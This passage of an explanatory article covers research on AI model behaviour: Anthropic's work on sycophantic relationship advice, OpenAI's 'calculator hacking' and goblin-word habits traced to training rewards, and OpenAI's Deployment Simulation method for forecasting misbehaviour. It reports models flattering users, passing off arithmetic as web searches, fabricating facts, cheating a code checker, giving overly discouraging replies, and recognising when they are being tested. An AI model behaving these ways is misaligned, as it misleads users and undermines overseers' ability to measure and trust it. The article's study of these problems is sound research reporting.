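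Counting conversations gives every sycophantic reply equal weight, though some may do more harm than others. Telling someone that their boyfriend sounds selfish may start an argument, while agreeing that a stranger's licence plate carried a message for them could feed a delusion, a danger OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to reduce. But a frank answer about faith is harder to define, and the grader may have marked down some replies that merely respected a user's beliefs, which would make the 38% figure too high.

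### What pushback explains

Anthropic attributed the higher rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to pushback, where the user disputes what Claude has said. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% across other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks this happens because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, and because Claude hears only one side of the story.

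Pushback alone can't explain much of the gap, though. Relationship chats had 6 more conversations with pushback per 100, and conversations with pushback were 9 percentage points more likely to contain sycophancy. That adds about half a point (0.06 × 9 = 0.54) to the sycophancy rate, while the gap was about 18 points, since the rate outside relationship chats works out at roughly 7%.

Pushback alone cannot explain the 25% rate in relationship chats, though it could have a much stronger effect there than elsewhere. Users pushed back in 21% of those chats, so at least 4 of the 25 points must come from conversations without pushback, and the true number is probably much higher. Hearing only one side of the story may matter more than the pressure, because Claude is missing the absent partner's version. Questions about a rash or a pension don't have this problem.

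The grader's rubric also inflates the link, because one criterion is whether Claude keeps its position when challenged, which it can fail only if someone challenges it.

### Turning a pattern into training data

Pushback may be only a small part of the cause of the sycophancy, but it is convenient to train on because Anthropic could describe how it happens without copying anyone's chat. The company identified the kinds of pushback that tended to draw out sycophantic replies, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then used these patterns to write synthetic scenarios about relationships.

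Suppose a user in one of these scenarios asks whether a forgotten anniversary shows that their partner doesn't care, and Claude answers that one missed date is weak evidence. The user calls this naive and lists eleven other grievances. Claude then writes two replies, one conceding that the partner clearly doesn't value the user, and another taking the new complaints seriously but pointing out that Claude still hasn't heard the partner's explanation. A separate copy of Claude grades both replies against Anthropic's constitution and should prefer the second. Anthropic didn't describe how it used the grades, but they probably served as a reward signal.

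Anthropic used users' behaviour to shape the questions and a written standard to choose the better answer. In OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, by contrast, users' thumbs-up clicks fed directly into the reward.

Writing scenarios around pushback also makes training more efficient, because the model learns most from a pair of replies when one is good and the other is bad. If Claude gave a sycophantic reply 9% of the time, and the two replies were independent, only about 16% of pairs would contain one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic reply (2 × 0.09 × 0.91). In a scenario hard enough that Claude gave a sycophantic reply half the time, 50% of pairs would.

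Staff also didn't have to guess at a user's exact words, as they might with needless refusals, because pushback is a pattern in how a conversation develops, which Clio's summaries can preserve. The method's weakness is the grader. If both replies flatter the user, it can only pick the less flattering one, and training may reinforce any subtle kind of flattery it misses.

Anthropic sampled the conversations in March and April and had trained and tested both models by April 30. It is unclear from these dates whether the whole process took a few weeks or the training drew on an earlier round of the same analysis.

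### Starting from a conversation that has already gone wrong

Anthropic tested the new models with a method it calls stress-testing. It collected real conversations about personal guidance that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. It then gave the new model part of each conversation, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own, a technique called prefilling, and graded what the model wrote next. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so changing course is harder when, for example, the earlier replies have blamed the user's sister for ten messages. OpenAI's hard tests of mental-health conversations put models in a similar position.

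Anthropic had good reason to use a test this hard, because results from its 4.5 models had shown that a model can behave well from a fresh start and still fail to recover from a bad one. In an automated audit, one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the result. Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic prefilled Opus 4.5 with a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time.

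On the 2026 stress test, Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate for relationship guidance was half that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also did better across personal guidance as a whole, and Anthropic found the improvements statistically significant.

Two of the study's examples show how Claude's responses changed. In one, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, then disputed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer, while Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In the other, a user wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview declined because it had too little information.

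### Did the retraining cause the improvement?

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't say how much of the drop came from the new training data. Many things change between Claude models, and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship scenarios. OpenAI trained a matched pair of models when it tested safe completions, so this kind of experiment is possible, though expensive.

Opus 4.7 was also less sycophantic on topics other than relationships. Anthropic sees this as a sign that the relationship training generalised, which is plausible because people push back about careers and money too. But an unrelated change that made the model less sycophantic about everything would produce the same result. A much larger drop in sycophancy on relationships than on other topics would favour Anthropic's explanation.

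Results on MASK, the honesty test that xAI also used for Grok, are mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both contradicted themselves under pressure in 9.8% of cases, while Mythos Preview did so in 4.4%. MASK has little to do with comforting someone after a break-up, so Opus 4.7 could have improved at one and not the other. But if the training had made the model generally better at withstanding pressure, its MASK score would probably have improved too.

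The choice of test conversations could also have exaggerated the gain. Suppose an older and a newer model each respond to the same 100 conversations. Each gives a sycophantic reply in 20, but only 10 of those conversations are the same for both models. If Anthropic tested both models on just the 20 conversations where the older one had failed, the older model would fail all 20 and the newer one 10. The newer model would appear half as sycophantic, even though both have the same rate across all 100 conversations.

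The size of this bias depends on which models produced the original conversations, and Anthropic describes them only as "prior generations of models". If they were all older than Opus 4.6, the test was roughly fair to both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If many of the conversations came from Opus 4.6, the test favoured Opus 4.7. Comparing fresh replies from each model to a random sample of guidance conversations would remove the bias, but the sample would contain far fewer difficult cases.

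Claude models also did nearly all the judging. Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations in the study, and another copy of Claude chose the better replies in training. In the earlier stress test, Sonnet 4.5 had corrected course only 16.5% of the time. It may be better at grading than that figure suggests, because spotting flattery in a transcript is easier than resisting it in conversation. Anthropic refined the grader's instructions and had people check a small number of its grades on conversations that users had given permission to review.

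Ordinary grading errors distort measured rates most where sycophancy is rare. If the grader caught 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a measured rate of 25% would mean a true rate of about 23.5%, but a measured rate of 7% would mean a true rate of only about 2%. Such errors would strengthen the case for starting with relationships if the grader was equally accurate on every topic.

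Outsiders would find the grading hard to check, since even the research groups that Anthropic let use Clio in 2026 received only aggregated results.

The most direct check would be to repeat the original measurement on ordinary conversations with Opus 4.7 and see whether the 25% had fallen. The stress test can't show this because nearly every conversation in it begins with Claude in the wrong.

### Wet blankets

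A model that disputed everything would do well on most of the stress test, because Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier models had been too agreeable. But users are sometimes right to push back. If someone mentions halfway through a conversation that their partner has emptied the joint account, Claude should change its assessment. Anthropic would also need conversations like that one in the test to catch a model that has become too stubborn.

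Anthropic had run into this trade-off before. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time in the earlier stress test, far more often than Opus 4.5, because Anthropic had emphasised pushback when training Haiku. Users in testing sometimes found the pushback excessive, so Anthropic toned it down in Opus 4.5, and believes this probably explains the gap between the two models.

The problem reappeared with Claude Sonnet 5, released two months after the guidance study. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer sycophantic replies from Sonnet 5 than from Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which it defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The finding comes from an automated audit like the one for Opus 4.5, in which Mythos Preview judged about 2,900 sessions. Because the scores depend on which situations Anthropic included, they can be used to compare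 the two models but not to estimate how often users would get such replies.

Anthropic calls the increase "potentially linked" to the fall in sycophancy. When its staff tried the model before release, they found it less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and cooler and more reserved in personal conversations. Outside testers observed much the same. In the audit, the model's warmth did not improve.

This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic over-corrected, but it doesn't show that the relationship scenarios were responsible. Anthropic hasn't said whether it used them to train Sonnet 5. When explaining the model's factual errors, it also described the second half of the training run as unhealthy, which could have affected the model's tone too. The audit's judge still rated Sonnet 5 better than its predecessor at acting in users' interests overall, despite the extra discouragement.

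Refusal tests wouldn't have caught the change, because Sonnet 5 refused harmless requests about as often as Sonnet 4.6 did. If someone asks for help planning a bakery and gets four paragraphs on how many bakeries fail, the response wouldn't count as a refusal or as sycophancy.

A discouraging reply may do the most harm to people with nowhere else to turn. In the guidance study, some users told Claude that they were asking an AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Others asked about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Only 22% of people mentioned seeking help from family, friends, professionals or online sources, although others may have done so without saying. Anthropic can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes to interview people after it advises them. Interviews could also show how many people gave up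 on a sound plan because Claude was pessimistic about it.

Anthropic's later models haven't improved steadily on related measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on the behavioural audit. That judgement covers everything from fraud to weapons, so it shows little about tone. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low. That pressure came from the company deploying the model, whereas the relationship scenarios had trained Claude to withstand pressure from the person asking for advice.

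## Two ChatGPT habits traced to training rewards

Anthropic could write a rubric for sycophancy in advance because it knew to look for it, but companies also find habits in real conversations that nobody had thought to test for. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT began presenting arithmetic as web searches and began mentioning goblins.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

ChatGPT's reasoning models can search the web with a browser tool. GPT-5.1 sometimes used this tool as a calculator, then behaved as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. The habit matters because people trust an answer more if they think ChatGPT has looked it up.

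A test that checks only the final answer would pass these replies whenever the answer was right. To catch the habit, a grader has to compare what the model did with how it presented its work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used graders that read the model's private reasoning as well as its reply.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers ChatGPT's reasoning models from August 2025 to March 2026. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in traffic from those models. At its peak, in GPT-5.1, it was also the most common misaligned behaviour in any of the releases.

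Calculator hacking may have caused most of the rise in deception with GPT-5.1. OpenAI reported an overall deception rate in real traffic of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 a month later, and put GPT-5 only slightly above GPT-5.2. But these totals also include invented facts, overconfidence and false claims about tools, and OpenAI didn't publish calculator hacking's share.

The habit persisted, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 from GPT-5.4 (about one in 2,800).

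OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in how the score works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) labels the behavior "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests that the model gained by not having to cite a source. In an invented example, a correct answer earns 1 point, using the browser adds 0.2, and failing to cite a page the model has read subtracts 0.3. A correct answer then earns 1.0 without the browser, 0.9 with a real search but a missing citation, and 1.2 with a sum typed into the browser, because there is no page to cite. Training on this reward would teach the model to do pointless sums in the browser. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues don't identify the real flaw.

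OpenAI described the habit in research published in December 2025. By March 2026 it was estimating before release how often a model would show the habit, but its forecast for GPT-5.4 was far too low.

### Counting goblins

After the GPT-5.1 launch, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

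OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time the company broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that changes ChatGPT's style. The "Nerdy" personality had a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

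In every 1,000 replies, the 25 Nerdy ones would contain two thirds of the goblin mentions and the other 975 would contain the rest, so a Nerdy reply would average about 78 times as many. If ChatGPT had just picked up an internet fashion, OpenAI would have expected a more even spread.

The playful prompt explained some of this, but mentions also seemed to be rising from one model to the next. So OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions.

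### From a word to a reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to search the replies that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared the reward scores of replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that didn't. Comparing replies to the same task matters because a fairy tale is more likely to mention a goblin than an answer to a tax question is, and may also get different scores for unrelated reasons.

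The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out for scoring replies that mentioned creatures such as goblins higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal unaffected by those mentions would do so in about half.

The comparison doesn't prove that the word itself earned the extra points. Replies that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. Engineers could test this by deleting the mentions of goblins from a set of replies and scoring them again. The answer makes little difference to the model's training, because reinforcement learning encourages whatever tends to appear in high-scoring replies.

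### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, they might have gone from 2% to 20% of replies with it and from 0.02% to 0.2% without it. Such growth leaves Nerdy's share of all goblin mentions unchanged, so the breakdown by personality would still show them concentrated in Nerdy while the habit grew everywhere.

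OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model learns to write more of them. Engineers then use some of the model's replies as examples to train it further or to train its successor, which reinforces the habit. In the examples for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and an unexpected number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

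The case prompted outside researchers to study when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on replies that always mentioned a goblin. In one example, a user asks the time in Perth and the reply includes goblin wisdom about it.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the prompt used in training | Mentions under other prompts |
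|---|---|---|
| Under "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Under a more distinctive prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a distinctive prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The figures for distinctive prompts are averages over three prompts. When Zhao and colleagues trained with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit also stayed mostly under that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points. They propose that a model has a default character that influences its replies under every prompt, and that training under a bland prompt changes this default, while training under an unusual one mostly changes a role specific to that prompt.

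These results suggest that OpenAI's feedback loop mattered more than direct leakage from the Nerdy reward. Once goblins had entered the examples used for general training, later personality training could make them more common everywhere, as in the last row. Direct leakage could still have started the process, since even 0.4% is 4,000 replies per million. The experiments used much smaller models than ChatGPT's and taught the habit by example instead of with a reward, so they can't show how much each route contributed.

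### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered out training examples that contained creature words.

OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of the goblin habit. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that setting. This is the clearest evidence that removing the setting would not have been enough to stop the habit.

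Employees noticed the goblin mentions as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions. The line forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*. Wired reported on the line before OpenAI had explained it. By then users were sharing examples, including a chat with nearly a dozen goblins and a software fix that Codex described as a "goblin with a flashlight", according to Futurism's *Creature Feature*.

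An instruction of this kind suppresses a habit without removing it. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to accept harmful requests accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. A prompt telling it to refuse cut the acceptance rate to 26.2%, while the original model, given the same prompt, accepted none. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instruction, for users who want the creature references back.

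Its account, published on April 29, gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the fix, so it doesn't show how well the changes to training worked.

### What made the cause possible to find

Four things helped OpenAI trace ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins: the company could count the mentions, it knew when the count changed, the mentions were concentrated in one product setting, and it had access to the training rewards.

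Counting a word takes little compute and is almost free of error. Measuring most other habits requires a grader, whose false positives can hide a change in a rare behaviour. If a grader caught every case of GPT-5.4's calculator hacking but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other replies, a doubling of the hacking rate would look like an increase of about a quarter.

OpenAI used the date of the change to decide which releases to examine. But each release combines many changes to training, so the date alone can't show which one was responsible. When GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI knew which update had caused it but never published a test that separated the effect of the thumbs-up reward from that of the other changes. In the goblin case, the breakdown by personality pointed to a particular part of the training.

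To find the cause, OpenAI then needed the replies from training and the score each reward signal had given them. Users could count goblins in their own chats and read the Codex instruction, but they could not check the rewards. The evidence for the cause therefore comes only from OpenAI, though Zhao and colleagues' experiments make the spread plausible.

Even with all this, OpenAI took about four months after the first count to find the cause, and in that time it began training GPT-5.5 on the contaminated examples. The first count also depended on a researcher happening to notice the word.

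### Why changes in tone or values are harder to trace

Searching for particular words would not reveal that a chatbot had become slightly more condescending or slightly quicker to take the user's side. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, distinguish how often a phrase appears from how often it is unwarranted. Software can count how often ChatGPT tells users they are right, but someone has to judge whether they were. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem with the frogs.

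A friendlier style can also come with more errors. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed users' false beliefs more often, yet their scores on standard benchmarks held up. A company that counted warm phrases would see the change in style but could easily miss the errors.

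The other clues may be missing too. A shift in values could build up over several releases, with no clear starting date, and it might affect all users about equally, with no cluster like the one in Nerdy's 2.5% of replies.

Auditing the rewards for condescension would also be harder. Codex could sort replies by whether they mentioned a goblin, but sorting them by condescension takes a grader, which may share the biases of the reward it is checking. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as a new one towards the styles of particular models. A simple correction reduced some of these biases, but others persisted.

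Fixing the reward could also be harder. OpenAI could delete the Nerdy signal because it was retiring the personality. But if the signal that trains a model to be helpful also trained it to flatter, OpenAI would have to correct the signal without making the model less helpful.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to limit unwanted habits before anyone has identified them. They trained a small model on programming problems with a checker that it could fool. It learned to cheat in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. They then repeated the training with a penalty for replies that, without a system prompt, differed from the original model's. Cheating fell to 0.2% or less under every prompt they tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. The method relies on the original model behaving well by default, so it would not remove a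 habit that was already there, such as the goblin habit that GPT-5.5 learned from its training examples.

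## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

Calculator hacking and the goblins both reached ChatGPT's users before OpenAI began counting them. In June 2026 the company described Deployment Simulation, a way to look for such habits before a model's release. OpenAI takes real conversations with the current model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often that reply breaks the rules or misleads the user. It had already tried early versions of the method on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

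The forecasts are rates for ordinary use, so OpenAI can check them after a release by measuring real conversations in the same way. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4. The forecasts predicted the direction of large changes well, but they missed two important increases and did no better overall than assuming nothing would change.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

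1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment built to resemble ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
4. Staff fix the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and the grader counts how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
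5. After the release, the same graders read real conversations with the new model, and staff compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to summarise a court case and then asked which year it was decided. The simulation keeps GPT-5.2's summary and has GPT-5.4 answer the second question. GPT-5.4 writes only that reply, so the simulation can't show how the user would have reacted to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

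OpenAI selects difficult conversations for Production Benchmarks but not for this simulation, so a simulated failure rate of 10 per 100,000 replies directly estimates the rate users will encounter.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four of ChatGPT's reasoning models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4, for which the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine were kinds of misalignment, such as lying about a tool's results. The data excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had opted out of training, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

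### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

An error of 5 cases per 100,000 would be trivial for a behaviour that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies, but serious for one that occurs once. Williams and colleagues therefore divide the larger of the two rates by the smaller:

error = max(forecast ÷ observed, observed ÷ forecast)

OpenAI reports a median forecast error of 1.5 across the releases it studied, where 1 is a perfect forecast. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a forecast of either 15 or 6.67 has an error of 1.5.

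The forecasts also had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

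### Predicting which way a rate will move

A company deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know what will get worse. Williams and colleagues tested how well the simulation predicts this for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gave 27 changes in real rates. They compared it with OpenAI's hard prompts, which predict an increase if the new model fails more of them than the old one.

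| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation predicted large changes clearly better than the hard prompts did. It was wrong about only one, sexual content in GPT-5.2, which rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies when both methods had predicted a fall. The hard prompts were wrong about six. Three of those concerned extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test could not predict any change.

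On smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists among its key points that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time, but that figure covers only the 13 large changes. For all 27 changes, it was 74%.

Only four of the 13 large changes came from GPT-5.4, the one release for which staff finalised the forecasts before looking at the outcomes. The simulation predicted all four correctly, and the hard prompts predicted two. The researchers applied the method to the earlier releases when OpenAI already knew how those models behaved.

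### The assumption that nothing changes

The simplest forecast for a new model is that it will misbehave at the same rate as the last one. This takes no work and is often close, because consecutive models tend to be similar.

Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues registered a test of whether the simulation gave better forecasts than this assumption. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of cases, then averaged the scores over all 20 behaviours. The simulation did better on 11 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

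Common behaviours count most in this test, and the simulation's results for two of them nearly offset each other. Its best forecast was for lying about tools, which it predicted would rise from 65.0 to 198.2 per 100,000. The observed rate was 206.8. It also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve from 267.7 to 127.2, but the rate rose to 322.3. Fabricated facts are those the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

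OpenAI points out that the simulation did better than assuming no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and that these matter most. This is a fair argument for using it, but the comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change will always do badly on behaviours that changed a lot. Nobody knows which behaviours those are until after the release. On the other nine behaviours, the simulation did better only three times.

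### The comparison with hard prompts

Hard prompts don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use, so the team had to estimate that rate from the hard-prompt scores. For each kind of disallowed content, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the three earlier models' failure rates on the hard prompts and in real use, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate in real use.

Converting scores on hard prompts into forecast violation rates works badly when a model gets a perfect score. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt about nonviolent wrongdoing, which gave a forecast of 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4.

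The simulation did better than the hard prompts on six of nine behaviours, with a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. However, the team revised its work twice, and the result changed each time.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against "nothing changes" | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts, made before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts, after improving the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
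| Final, after correcting the inputs | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team made the April forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. After looking, it found an error in its calculation of the hard-prompt forecasts and a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made the simulation look more accurate, so there is no sign that the team adjusted the analysis in its own favor. But the corrected result depends on changes made after the team saw the outcomes, so, as Williams and colleagues say, it should not count as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones that existed when OpenAI released the model, didn't clearly beat either alternative.

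### The misses

The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
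| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, a behavior that OpenAI traced to a flaw in a training reward. The simulation predicted that the behavior would almost disappear, but it became more than three times as common. Based on the prediction, OpenAI would have expected about 12 cases in 700,000 replies, but it found about 246.

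The forecast error on emotional reliance was smaller but arguably more serious, because replies that break OpenAI's rules on it can harm the user. In March, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.4 gave an early forecast that 99.9904% of replies would comply with those rules, slightly more than for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 also scored higher than GPT-5.2 in tests with a simulated user, 0.985 against 0.953. But in real use, the rate of violations rose about two and a half times. It was still low, at about one reply in 3,100.

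The forecasts also tended to be too low. The final forecasts were below the observed rate for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, above it for two and equal to it for one. In the March safety report, 10 of the 11 forecasts were too low, although OpenAI had expected real rates to be lower than its forecasts because other safeguards would stop some bad replies. OpenAI has changed the simulation since March, so the comparison is rough. A method that tends to underestimate harm is more dangerous in a release decision than one that errs equally in both directions.

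### Why the forecasts missed

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and conversations then match those in real use, so any remaining gap between the simulated and observed rates comes from the simulated environment.

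The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Emotional reliance was off by a factor of 3.0, so the environment must have contributed to that error too.

The team has since fixed what it suspects was the main fault, a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. Tools are a harder problem because a web search can return different results from one day to the next, and a model that gets different results may behave differently.

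This is better news for OpenAI than the alternative, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control how people use a new model. But the four models in the study were fairly similar. A model with quite new abilities might attract requests that no old conversation contains, and even a perfect replay of old conversations wouldn't show how it handled them.

For a typical behaviour, the rate also varied more between weeks of a single release than it changed from one release to the next. OpenAI sometimes edits the system prompt after a release, which may explain part of the variation within a release. The team had sampled conversations from a long period, and now thinks it would have been better to use only the most recent ones.

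### What 700,000 conversations can rule out

The simulation is also meant to find habits that nobody has thought to count. The researchers found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1. They call this limited evidence because it is a single case, the habit was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they ran the audit.

For GPT-5.4, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. To determine what this rules out, it assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times. It allowed for up to 10 new behaviours and limited the chance of missing one or more of them to 5%, which means a 0.5% limit for each.

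A behaviour that occurs 20 times on average in a sample of this size has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The lowest rate that the audit can rule out is therefore:

20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

This is about one reply in 35,000. With the 200,000 conversations that OpenAI had for each of the earlier models, the limit would be 0.01%.

Rarer behaviours can easily go undetected. One that occurs once in 100,000 replies would appear about seven times in the sample, with only about a 17% chance of appearing at least 10 times. It would still occur 1,000 times a day on a service that sent 100 million replies daily. Assuming that the audit always catches a behaviour with 10 examples is also generous, because 10 odd replies among 700,000 are easy to miss.

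Counting a known behaviour is easier because a grader has instructions for recognising it. Even so, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million would have about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the excess. OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for the rarest and worst harms.

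### Whether the model can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with users. The researchers measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Monitors checked the model's private reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for thoughts about how it might be graded or supervised.

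| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Tests are usually recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

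The simulated conversations looked slightly less like tests than real ones did. According to a reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues, this is because tool errors and other surprises can make a model suspect a test, and these seem to occur less often in the simulation. If so, the difference is a small sign that the simulation isn't fully realistic.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

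Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files, run programs and contact other systems, often hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the result of each action.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to its Codex agent. They showed a judge model a real continuation of a task and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. With no extra help, the simulations fooled it 11.6% of the time. The rate reached 49.5% once the simulating model could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool results, and use network services with read-only access.

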